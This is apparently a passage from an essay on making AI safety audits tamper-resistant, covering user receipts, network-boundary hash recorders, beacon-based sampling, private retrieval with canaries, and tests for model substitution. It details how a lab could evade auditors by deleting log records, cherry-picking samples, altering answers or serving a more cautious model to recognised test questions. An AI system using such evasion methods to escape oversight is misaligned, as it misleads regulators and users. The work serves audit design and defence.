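### Receipts in users' hands

Certificate Transparency is a good model for a second record. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, and anyone who has seen that timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log. If the log-keeper can't produce one, the timestamp it signed is evidence against it.

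The example lab could issue receipts in the same way. At the end of each conversation, its server would hash the text together with a random string, sign the hash and the time, and send the result to the user's device. The auditor would later collect some receipts and ask the lab to find each one in the log. A receipt doesn't reveal what the user wrote. Competitors can't forge receipts because only the lab has the signing key, so receipts are harder to abuse than the noised reports discussed earlier.

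Suppose the lab drops 1,000 of its 1,000,000 records. Each randomly chosen receipt has a 0.1 percent chance of belonging to one of them, so the chance that k receipts expose at least one omission is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^k.

This reaches 95 percent at about 2,995 receipts. If the lab drops only 600 records, the auditor needs 4,992 receipts, and if it drops 100, the auditor needs about 30,000. The number of receipts needed is roughly three divided by the fraction of records missing. For a given fraction, the total number of records hardly matters. If a lab with 100 million conversations dropped one in a thousand, about 2,995 receipts would still be enough.

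The calculation assumes that every conversation is equally likely to be in the sample. Users whose conversations broke a rule may be reluctant to send even a receipt, because the auditor could guess what the conversation was about if it turned out to be missing. If these users were half as likely as others to send their receipts, the auditor would need about 6,000 receipts. If none of them sent receipts, no number would be enough. Recruiting users in advance and collecting all their receipts automatically would help, because users would no longer decide whether to send a receipt for each conversation.

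The lab could also refuse to issue receipts for conversations that it intends to drop. It would have to identify them immediately, and their users would be left without receipts. To address the same problem in Certificate Transparency, Laurie and colleagues intend browsers eventually to reject any certificate that is not in a log. A business customer could similarly have its software discard any answer that arrives without a valid receipt. That wouldn't work in the lab's own app, because the lab could leave the rule out.

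### Control over the questions

Financial auditors check a company's records by writing to its banks and customers. The PCAOB's *The Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023), also called AS 2310, requires the auditor to choose the items to confirm and to exchange requests and answers directly with the outside party. If the company carried the letters, it could intercept or alter them. The board said in the Federal Register (2023) that it revisited the old rule after continued inspection findings and enforcement cases, including some in which auditors had failed to keep control of the process.

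The PCAOB standard lets an intermediary pass on messages electronically, unless the company could override the intermediary's safeguards, for example because it owns the intermediary. Under a similar rule, an AI auditor could not collect receipts through the lab's app, because the lab wrote the app and can update it.

The standard also bars auditors from relying solely on confirmation letters that ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees with the company's figure. These letters provide much less evidence than ones that require an answer. A button in the chatbot for reporting missing conversations would have the same weakness. If nobody pressed it, the log might be complete, or the users might never have checked.

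To test whether the log is complete, the auditor has to start from outside records and look for them in the log. If the auditor instead picks 3,000 conversations from the lab's log and asks the users to confirm them, the users may confirm every one, but the 600 deleted conversations will never come up. Similarly, under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who asks a bank about a company's cash should consider asking about loans and credit lines too. The answer could reveal a debt that the company left off its books.

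Banks have staff to answer such letters. Among a chatbot's users, only business customers are likely to have such staff, so they would probably give the auditor the best answers.

### Bills and other people's servers

Invoices can serve as a second record of usage. Labs usually charge business customers by the amount of text their models process, so the invoices should agree with the log. To remove a conversation from both, a lab would have to give up the payment or falsify its accounts, which financial auditors also check. But invoices tend to show only totals. A thousand missing conversations would change the total by about 0.1 percent, a gap that could easily be mistaken for the effect of refunds and failed requests. Flat monthly subscriptions don't provide even this check, because the fee doesn't depend on usage.

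The company that hosts the lab's computers knows how long they ran and how much power they used. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose using power meters and similar sensors to check whether a lab's declared work accounts for everything its chips did. They expect significant error margins. The method could reveal a large secret training run, but not something as small as 600 conversations.

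An AI agent's actions in the outside world usually involve someone else's computer. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol in which the service that an agent calls signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company that runs it has the signing key, so neither can forge the receipt. Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds of the service's computing time.

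Figuera designed this for customers who don't trust the company that runs their agent. In an audit of a lab's own agents, the lab is the owner, so only the party under investigation could read the receipts. The service would have to encrypt them to the auditor as well. Even without that change, an auditor who knew the agents' access tokens could count the receipts, because each one carries an unencrypted reference to the token.

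The protocol has other gaps, most of which Figuera points out. An agent that calls no outside services leaves no receipts, and a service could help the lab by issuing false ones. The operator of the public log could return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass every check. To catch this, the auditor could download the entire log or compare several logs from different operators. An agent that broke into a system without a valid token would not trigger a receipt, so the auditor would have to rely on the victim's ordinary server records. The greatest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera put adoption at zero in 2026.

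Outside records can be ambiguous too. In an example Zhao invented, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the firm's mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor should give a verdict of "undecidable" and name the record that would have shown which explanation was true.

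### A recorder at the edge of the data centre

Researchers who study agreements between rival countries have developed the most thorough ways of recording from outside, because they assume the inspected country may be determined to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of data centre fences and entrances, and suggests that inspectors may also want to monitor the network traffic in and out.

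Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device for that traffic. It would sit on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. In an audit, it would work as follows:

1. The device hashes everything that enters or leaves, in blocks of a fixed size.
2. It sends the hashes to the auditor, who records when each one arrived. The lab keeps the full data.
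3. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random, and the lab has to produce the matching data.
4. A separate facility repeats the computation and checks that it gives the same output. The auditor learns the result of the check but doesn't see the data.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. For example, the lab might worry that the device is leaking secrets to the auditor, so an optical splitter gives the lab a copy of everything on the auditor's line.

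The auditor then has the equivalent of a receipt for every conversation, and no user has to volunteer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1 percent of the records. The auditor would also have to check that each conversation the lab produces in response to a challenge is in the safety log. Otherwise the lab could delete 600 violations from the log and answer challenges from private copies.

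The full device has not yet been built, and it would work only if guards or inspectors made sure that no other connection left the building. Cankaya and colleagues think a determined operator could still hide some information in a model's outputs, which vary slightly from run to run. This is a serious problem for a treaty meant to stop a country from using the results of secret work, but a smaller one for safety auditors looking for ordinary conversations with customers.

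### Use inside the lab

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a lab's internal use of AI, but receipts are of little use there. Employees could keep receipts, but on devices the lab owns, and an automated agent would store its receipts on the lab's servers. The calculation that 2,995 receipts are enough depends on the lab being unable to choose which receipts survive.

A recorder at the edge of the data centre would cover some internal use. If an employee in an office talked to an unreleased model in the data centre, the conversation would cross the boundary and leave a hash, but messages between agents inside the building would not. Baker and colleagues discuss recording samples of the traffic between chips, but capturing all of it would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. Keeping error margins small might require a device for every chip, or millions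 of devices worldwide. One device per server rack would be far cheaper but less precise.

That leaves people as the most practical second source for internal use. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, which gives some idea of how many people might notice a large deception. They also warn that this protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

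### Storage, delay and the danger of a second copy

Storage is a minor expense. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the worst case for a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. In a year, the auditor would collect 200 petabytes of hashes, and the lab would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of data. Hard drives for the lab's share would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 percent of the data centre's cost. The estimate assumes that every token (a word or piece of a word) travels in its own packet and gets its own hash. More efficient packaging could reduce these amounts by several orders of magnitude.

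The table applies these assumptions to the example lab's million conversations a month, each with 2,000 tokens of output. For user receipts, it uses the size and computing time of Figuera's receipts.

| Outside record | Storage per month | Added delay | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly roots with 15 witness signatures | 1–2 megabytes | None | How many conversations there were |
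| User receipts | About 0.5 gigabytes | Under 1 millisecond | When people used the chatbot, and perhaps who they were |
| Hashes at the network boundary | 64 gigabytes for the auditor, 400 for the lab | 10–100 milliseconds | Very little, if each hash covers enough text |
| Full copy of the log | About 10 gigabytes | None | Everything users wrote |

Even at the 400-gigabyte rate, one large hard drive would take nearly six years to fill. Few users would notice a delay of a tenth of a second. Engineering costs more than storage. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device and to spend comparatively little on parts. Their estimate doesn't include securing the building.

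An auditor can guess a short text or a small number from its hash by trying every possibility. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, there would be only about 200,000 possibilities. To make guessing harder, Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together. The random string in a user's receipt also makes guessing harder.

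If an outsider held a full copy of the log, the lab would gain nothing by deleting records later, but thieves would have a second place to steal a million private conversations. If the lab and the outsider each had a 1 percent chance of a breach in a given year, the copy would roughly double the risk to users. An auditor that held copies for several labs would be an even more attractive target. Encryption can limit the damage. Schneier and Kelsey described a way to keep a log on an insecure machine so that an attacker who takes over the machine can't read the earlier entries or change them undetected, but someone still has to keep the keys safe.

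Most audits can work without a full copy of the logs. Zhao recommends that a second record contain only the fields needed to settle the claim, with limits on who can see it and for how long. A hash and a time are enough to establish that a conversation took place. The text can stay with the lab, as long as the lab must produce it when the auditor selects that conversation.

The lab might then delete the worst conversations and say it lost them, so the auditor should count any record the lab can't produce as a violation, unless the user asked for the deletion. If the example lab deleted 600 of its 1,000 violations, its count would still be 1,000. The rule is harsh on a lab with a genuine disk failure, since losing one harmless conversation in a thousand would double its count, but the lab could prevent this with a backup that costs almost nothing.

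## Sampling: who chooses the cases

Even if a log is complete, an auditor can't read a million conversations, and most of them are private. Someone has to choose a few thousand to check. If the lab chooses, it can supply a sample that resembles the full log in every respect except the one being audited.

### Samples that pass as representative

In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019) studied how a company could hide discrimination in this way. The company in their study makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and publishes some of them as evidence that it treats two groups equally. The measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes".

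Someone cheating crudely would publish extra approvals from the disadvantaged group. The sample might then contain too many people of one age or from one postcode, and an outsider who knew the population could notice. To avoid this, Fukuchi and colleagues' method first fixes how many approvals and refusals to take from each group, so that the gap shrinks. It then picks the individuals who keep the sample as close as possible to the full data in other respects. It measures closeness by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far someone would have to move the points of one dataset to turn it into the other. For a few thousand records, a computer finds the best sample in seconds.

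In an invented loan example with 1,000 applicants, the company approved one group 20 percentage points more often than the other. A biased sample of 200 showed a gap of less than 10 points. A detector then compared incomes in the sample with those of 200 other applicants, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. When the company chose its overall approval rate well, the detector flagged the sample about 5 percent of the time, which is the test's false alarm rate on honest data.

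Fukuchi and colleagues also tried two real datasets. One contains scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and gives black defendants higher scores. The other, called Adult, contains census records in which 30 percent of the men but only 10 percent of the women have high incomes. The biased samples had 2,000 records each, drawn from 4,000 for COMPAS and 20,000 for Adult. In both cases the biased samples shrank the gap between groups, and a well-chosen one was about as close to independent reference data as a random sample was.

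More tests help, but not reliably. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave the detector the full dataset and seven statistical tests. They measured fairness by dividing the lower group's rate of "yes" by the higher group's, a ratio that many rules require to be at least 0.8. On three of seven datasets, a cheating company could reach 0.8 without failing any test, even when it had to hand over 20 percent of its data. In the most extreme case, a set of bank account records with a true ratio of 0.35, the company could show a perfect 1 with a 10 percent sample and 0.80 with a 20 percent sample. On the Adult dataset, it could raise the ratio only from 0.30 to 0.54 with the smaller sample and 0.42 with the larger.

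The bank data were easy to fake because only about 1 percent of the records had a positive outcome, so changing a few of them was enough. Safety violations are even rarer. A random sample of 10,000 conversations from the example lab would contain about ten violations. If the lab replaced six of those with harmless conversations of the same length and in the same languages, no test of overall resemblance would detect six changes in 10,000.

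The lab could bias the result without swapping anything. About one random sample in 34 contains four violations or fewer, so the lab could draw a few dozen samples and hand over the one with the fewest violations. Each sample would be random, and the only dishonest step would be choosing among them.

Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors to ask for large samples and not to let the audited company choose the sample freely. They also want auditors to have access to the full data where possible. But an auditor with the full data could calculate the ratio directly, and the example lab's auditor can't have the full data without reading a million private conversations.

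### Searches that the company can see

Letting the auditor choose the cases isn't enough if the company can see the choices and still change the records. Anyone can search Facebook and Instagram advertisements by keyword in Meta's public Ad Library. According to Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which draws on internal documents, Meta realised Japanese regulators were using the library to judge how well the company dealt with scams.

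Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. A Japanese legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

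A Meta spokesman told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He also said that user reports of scams had halved in a year. The deletions presumably protected some users. But once Meta had cleaned up the results of particular searches, regulators could no longer learn much from them about the advertisements they hadn't searched for.

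Those other advertisements may still be a large problem. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* put the number of scam advertisements in the millions and their views in the EU in the billions. The finding concerns how Meta assessed and reduced the risk, not the Ad Library searches, and Meta can still contest it.

An AI lab could respond to an auditor in the same way. If the auditor searched the example lab's log every month for conversations about explosives, the lab could clean up that topic and neglect the others. The lab should therefore learn the auditor's choices only when it can no longer change the records.

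### Commit first, draw afterwards

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a system called NoCherry that enforces this order. In the example lab, it would work as follows:

1. The lab and the auditor agree on how many conversations to open and on an exact rule for turning a random number into a list of conversations.
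2. The lab publishes a commitment to every conversation in the month's log.
3. Several independent servers record when the commitment arrived and sign receipts for it.
4. A public source of randomness publishes a number that nobody could have predicted at step 3.
5. Anyone can apply the rule to the number and the commitment, and everyone gets the same list.
6. The lab opens exactly the conversations on the list. The auditor checks each one against the commitment and grades it.

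If the lab fails to open a conversation on the list, it fails the audit. It can't replace a conversation either, because the replacement wouldn't match the commitment.

The number at step 4 comes from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers on a fixed schedule. NIST has designed a format for beacons that publish 512 random bits at a time, for example once a minute. NoCherry uses drand, a beacon that publishes a number every three seconds and is run by a group of organisations. No single member can predict or control the number, but a large enough group of them acting together could. *Randomness Beacon Applications* (Brandão, 2021) points out that the rule at step 1 has to be precise. If the lab and the auditor had agreed only to "use the beacon to pick 3,000 conversations", the lab could try different ways of doing so until it liked the result.

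An auditor could instead choose the cases at random in private. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), customers use their own randomness to decide which parts of an AI company's work to inspect. This works well for a customer who only needs to convince himself, as long as the company commits before it learns his choices. But a regulator or a member of the public couldn't tell whether an auditor had really chosen at random or had picked cases to help the lab. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking how a company trained a model, avoids this problem by taking its random number from a beacon or a blockchain after the company has committed.

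NoCherry's servers don't communicate with each other, so they need a way to agree on which beacon round to use. The lab writes the current round's number into its commitment, and the draw uses the round two later. A server that receives the commitment too late must reject it. In tests without this rule, small delays led three servers to assign the same commitment to different rounds and therefore draw different samples. With the rule, all 807 accepted submissions used the correct round.

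Making the commitments takes very little computing. A laptop committed to 100,000 items in a fifth of a second, and the commitments took up about 67 bytes each, or 67 megabytes for the example lab's million conversations. A Merkle tree would shrink that to a single root, plus a short inclusion proof for each conversation the lab opens. Karamuk and colleagues plan to add this option.

The choice of sampling unit matters more than the amount of computing required. *Trusting What You Cannot See* notes that a cheat's best strategy is to concentrate the tampering in as few blocks as possible. Suppose the example lab committed to its log as 1,000 files of 1,000 conversations each, and put all 1,000 violations in one file. An auditor who opened three files would read 3,000 conversations but have only a 0.3 percent chance of seeing a violation. If the auditor drew 3,000 conversations separately,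 the chance would be 95 percent.

### How many cases to draw

If 1 in 1,000 of the committed conversations broke the rule, the auditor needs a random sample of 2,995 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a violation, by the same formula as for receipts. Drawing without repeats reduces that number by only a few. The lab would have to reveal about 0.3 percent of its users' conversations to the auditor.

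If the lab deletes half the violations before it commits, the rate falls to 1 in 2,000 and the auditor needs 5,990 conversations. An auditor who didn't know this and stopped at 2,995 would still have a 78 percent chance of seeing a violation. If the lab deletes all the violations, no sample is large enough. Karamuk and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the committed set. Evidence that this set is complete has to come from outside, such as from users' receipts.

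Random sampling is also likely to miss serious violations when they are rare. If 12 of the million conversations contained such violations, a sample of 10,000 would have an 11 percent chance of including one. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the lab would have to open about 221,000. An auditor looking for such cases would do better to examine every conversation that an agreed filter flags, and to use the random sample to find out what the filter misses.

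Finding one violation disproves a claim of zero, but the example lab is more likely to claim 400. To distinguish 400 from a true figure of 1,000, the auditor could draw 20,000 conversations, which should contain about 8 violations if the lab is honest and 20 if it isn't. If the auditor rejected the claim on finding 14 or more, it would have about a 3 percent chance of wrongly accusing an honest lab and a 93 percent chance of catching the dishonest one.

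The auditor needs only a quarter as many conversations if the lab has to commit to its own verdict on each one as well as the text. A lab that admits to 400 of 1,000 violations must then have labelled the other 600 harmless, and the spot check of 5,000 conversations described in the first section would probably find one of those. A single wrong label could be an honest mistake, so the auditor would want to check more conversations before accusing the lab.

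### Drawing again until the result is good

The lab could still get several draws by making several commitments. Each time it reordered the conversations or changed the random strings that hide them, it would get a different sample, and it could then publish only the version with the best result. Karamuk and colleagues give the example of an auditor who inspects a tenth of a dataset of 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. The auditor misses all ten 35 percent of the time with one draw, but 88 percent of the time if the owner secretly makes five draws and picks the best. An auditor who opens 2,995 of the example lab's conversations has only a 5 percent chance of missing every violation, but fourteen secret draws would give the lab a better than even chance of getting a sample with no violations.

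To prevent this, the lab and the auditor agree in advance on a name for the audit, such as "October log", and each server accepts only one commitment under that name. The auditor also chooses which servers must sign. If at least one of them is honest, the lab can't get a full set of signatures for two versions.

The lab might also abandon a bad draw, blame a server that didn't respond and ask to start again under a new name. To prevent this, the auditor queries every server directly after the draw to see which commitment it holds. If any server holds one that the lab has signed, the lab must complete that audit or fail it. This rule is harsh when a server really has broken down. A longer wait between the commitment and the draw would make such failures rarer, and an hour's wait matters little in a monthly audit.

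These rules can't stop someone who can keep creating new identities, but that is a minor problem for an audit of one known lab with one log per month. The lab may not need separate servers if outside witnesses already sign the log's root every hour, as described in the previous section. The auditor can then apply the next beacon number to the last root of the month.

### Reading answers without showing which ones

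An auditor may also want to put test questions to a model. A lab that knows the questions can change a few answers, and a few may be enough. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how few in an audit of fairness. Suppose the rules allow a demographic parity gap of t, but the model's real gap is d. Each changed answer moves the gap by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the number of questions about the smaller group. The lab therefore has to change at least

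(d − t) · n_min

answers. With 400 questions, half about each group, hiding an excess of 0.01 takes only two.

The auditor's main defence is to include canaries, questions whose true answers it already knows from another source. It could have asked them earlier through the lab's public service, for example. If the lab changes m of n answers, the chance that at least one of k canaries exposes it is

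1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k,

where q is the chance that the lab fails to recognise a canary. With five canaries and a q of 0.8, the two changed answers have about a 2 percent chance of coming to light.

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol called R²esPIR, which hides the questions that count among a larger set:

1. The lab and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions, say 2,000.
2. The lab runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers.
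3. The auditor secretly picks 400 at random and adds a few canaries from the candidate set.
4. The auditor retrieves those answers without revealing which ones it is reading.
5. It calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

Step 4 uses private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which entry it was. Suppose the lab holds the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 separately and sends them to the lab, which can multiply and add the encrypted numbers but can't read them. The lab multiplies each one by the answer in the same position and adds the results, which gives an encrypted 0 + 0 + 1 + 0. The auditor decrypts this and gets 1, the third answer. The lab has done the same work on all four answers and can't tell which one the auditor wanted.

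Godinot and colleagues use a version called VeriSimplePIR, which also lets the auditor check that the lab hasn't changed its answers since step 2. In their tests, a lookup in a 128-kibibyte database took 1.1 milliseconds and transferred about 8 kibibytes, not counting the initial setup. A database of that size can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, so an auditor could read 400 of them in less than half a second. Lookups took 117 milliseconds in a 1-gibibyte database and 3.6 seconds in an 8-gibibyte one. A chatbot's full answers would take longer to retrieve than a yes or a no. The lab also has to run its model on 2,000 questions instead of 400, which takes five times as much computing.

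### How much the hiding helps

When the lab doesn't know which 400 answers count, it has to reduce the gap across all 2,000 and leave a margin for an unlucky draw. Godinot and colleagues prove that the lab passes with a probability of at least 1 − u if it changes

(d − t + √(2·ln(4/u)/n_min)) · N_min

answers, where N_min is the number of candidate questions about the smaller group. With 1,000 candidates and 200 audit questions for each group, an excess of 0.01 and a u of 5 percent, this comes to 220. Changing 220 of the 2,000 answers gives the five canaries a 37 percent chance of exposing the lab, compared with 2 percent in the ordinary audit.

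But the theorem shows only that 220 changes are enough. The lab can typically pass with far fewer, because the margin comes from a conservative inequality that holds for any data. Suppose the model says "yes" to 63 percent of one group and 37 percent of the other, a gap of 0.26, and the maximum allowed is 0.25. The table gives approximate chances, using a normal distribution for the random variation in sampling.

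| Audit | Answers changed | Chance that the gap passes | Chance that five canaries expose the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 of 400 | Certain | 2% |
| R²esPIR | None | 41% | 0% |
| R²esPIR | 10 of 2,000 | 50% | 2% |
| R²esPIR | 80 of 2,000 | 95% | 15% |
| R²esPIR | 220 of 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 37% |

Ten changes reduce the gap across all the candidates to exactly 0.25, so the gap in a random sample of 400 is about as likely to fall below the limit as above it. A lab that accepts those odds runs no greater risk from the canaries than it would in an ordinary audit. A lab that wants a 95 percent chance of passing needs about 80 changes, and the canaries then expose it 15 percent of the time.

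Hiding the questions still helps, because the lab can no longer guarantee a pass by changing two answers. But the table shows that 400 questions are too few to measure an excess of 0.01. Even a lab that changes nothing passes 41 percent of the time, and an honest lab with a gap just under the limit would fail nearly half the time.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three datasets: credit card customers who might default, the COMPAS records, and HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts. In each case the lab wants to hide half of its model's gap, and the audit covers half of the candidate questions. The detection rates below are calculated from the formulas for 50 canaries, not measured in actual attempts to cheat.

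| Dataset and groups | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, R²esPIR | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, education | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit cards, age | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
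| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Godinot and colleagues report that their protocol, R²esPIR, often roughly doubles the chance of detection. This doubling comes from their assumption that under R²esPIR the lab removes the entire gap the rules allow, but in the ordinary audit it removes only half. If it removed half in both, the share of changed answers would be the same, and so would the chance of detection. The assumption applies in all seven settings, because the margin in the formula is larger than the gap, so the lab can't reach the formula's target even by removing the gap completely.

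A lab facing R²esPIR would probably remove somewhat more than half, to be safe. In the COMPAS audit by race, about 94 changes would give the lab an 80 percent chance of passing, the level Godinot and colleagues had in mind. The 50 canaries would then expose the lab about 75 percent of the time, which is closer to the ordinary audit's 68 percent than to the 90 percent in the table.

They also recommend a large candidate set because the lab then has to change more answers, but canary detection depends on the share of answers changed, which stays the same. The formula gives about 220 changes for 2,000 candidates and 2,200 for 20,000, which is 11 percent in both cases. Adding canaries would help much more than adding candidates. Balancing the groups would too, because only 8 percent of the HateDay candidates belong to the smaller group, so a few changes there are enough to close the gap.

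### Choosing better canaries

For rare violations, the choice of canaries matters even more. Suppose an auditor sends the example lab 10,000 test questions, and its chatbot would break a safety rule on ten of them. The lab changes six of those answers. Five ordinary canaries with a q of 0.8 would have only a 0.2 percent chance of exposing the lab, because it has no reason to change the answers to harmless questions. But if the canaries are questions on which the chatbot is known to break the rule, and the lab hides 60 percent of the bad answers, each canary has a 48 percent chance of exposing it, and five have about a 96 percent chance. The auditor would need questions that reliably produce a violation, since chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

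The auditor can find such questions by using the chatbot as an ordinary customer, without telling the lab. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the lab also commits to a record of its computation with every response it gives to any user. The auditor sends questions that look like a normal user's and identifies itself only after the answers arrive. It then demands proof that the answers came from the model the lab had promised to use.

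For a single audit, private information retrieval may be more than the auditor needs. If the lab commits to all 2,000 answers and a beacon then picks 400 for it to open, the lab can't tailor its answers to the selection either, and outsiders can check that the draw was fair. In R²esPIR, outsiders have to trust that the auditor drew at random. Secrecy helps when audits are repeated. The lab never learns which answers the auditor read, so it can't identify the canaries, and the auditor can use them again next month.

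Neither method hides that all 2,000 questions belong to an audit. The lab could run them all on a more cautious model than the one its customers use, and only the canaries could reveal the difference.

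## Checking that the tested model is the deployed model

Model substitution occurs when an auditor tests a different system from the one that answers users or staff. The two systems may differ in their model, model version, system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) or safeguards. Suppose the example lab's customers use a chatbot that breaks the safety rule 1,000 times in a million conversations, but the auditor tests a version that would break it 400 times. Even if the auditor chose the questions well and graded every answer correctly, the published figure would be 600 too low.

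### Cases of substitution

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

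In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model took second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had entered an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation, not the one it had released to developers. It had mentioned this in its announcement, but the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have been clearer. The released version later came 32nd.

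Substitution can also happen without a decision by management. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, give two examples from 2025. Rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok on three occasions. At Anthropic, faults in the serving equipment degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, and at their peak affected 16 percent of requests to one model. An auditor who had tested either chatbot shortly before these changes would have reported on a system that some users were no longer getting.

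Resellers substitute models too. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models offered by three unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to the large labs. Eleven failed a test that identifies a model from its style of answering. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent when the researchers bought access from Google, but about 37 percent through the resellers.

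### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor can't verify that two systems run the same model by asking both the same question and checking for identical answers. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and even without that randomness, small differences in hardware and software change the text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned the randomness off and sent 100 questions to commercial services running two open models. None of the answers exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own computers. Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't work either, because a system prompt can make it give a false name.

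The auditor therefore has to compare many answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the approach that most later work builds on. In an audit it would work as follows:

1. The auditor picks 25 questions and decides in advance how often a false alarm is acceptable, say 5 percent of the time.
2. The auditor asks each question ten times through the connection that the lab provides for the audit, and ten times through ordinary paid accounts.
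3. For every pair of answers to the same question, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. The program averages these counts for pairs from the audit connection (A), for pairs from the ordinary accounts (U) and for mixed pairs (M), and calculates D = A + U − 2M.
5. It shuffles the answers between the two groups at random 1,000 times and calculates D again each time.
6. If fewer than 50 of the shuffles give a D as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the two systems differ.

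Suppose two answers from the audit connection agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from ordinary accounts agree at 11, and one answer from each source agree at 9. D is then 12 + 11 − (2 × 9) = 5. If the same model produced both sets of answers, the three averages would be equal apart from chance, and D would be close to 0.

Step 6 limits false alarms to about 5 percent per test. Over twelve monthly audits, an honest lab would have a 46 percent chance of at least one false accusation. A limit of 0.4 percent per test would reduce that chance to just under 5 percent, but the auditor would miss more real substitutions.

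With ten answers per question, Gao and colleagues' test had a median chance of 77.4 percent of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a hidden watermark to its text. It almost always detected a swap between entirely different models, except within the Llama family, where it caught about three swaps in four. They then spent less than a dollar per test to check 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave different answers from the model Meta had published. The test doesn't show why the answers differed, and some providers may have compressed the model to save money and seen nothing wrong with that.

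Gao and colleagues compared most services with a published model, but their test needs only two sets of answers. Auditors can therefore use it at the largest labs, which mostly do not publish their best models, by collecting one set through the audit connection and the other through ordinary accounts.

### Questions that bring out the difference

The substitutions the test can find depend on the questions it uses. Gao and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a model on code, and their test detected the change more than half the time even though its questions came from Wikipedia. A lab that trained a more cautious model for the auditor would therefore run a real risk of being caught with almost any questions. But if the lab left the model alone and added a filter that blocks questions about weapons, the answers about Wikipedia articles would not change and the test would find nothing.

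The auditor should therefore put safety questions to both the deployed chatbot and the audit version and compare how often each breaks the rule. If ordinary questions make the deployed chatbot break the rule 0.1 percent of the time and the audit version 0.04 percent, the auditor would need about 30,000 answers from each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If difficult questions raise those rates to 10 percent and 4 percent, about 280 answers from each are enough.

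The questions an auditor sends through ordinary accounts must not look like a test. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could check incoming questions against known test sets and send any matches to a better model. An AI lab could similarly give cautious answers to every question it recognises from an ordinary account. Those answers would then match the ones from the audit, and the auditor would not see how the deployed model treats other users. The auditor therefore needs unpublished questions in the style of real users, and a new set each time.

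Passing the test never shows that two systems are identical. The auditor should publish the smallest difference the test would probably have caught, because a test with 25 questions and one with 2,500 can both end in "no difference found".

### Newer tests and their failures

A lab could also use a substitute for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed version of the model.

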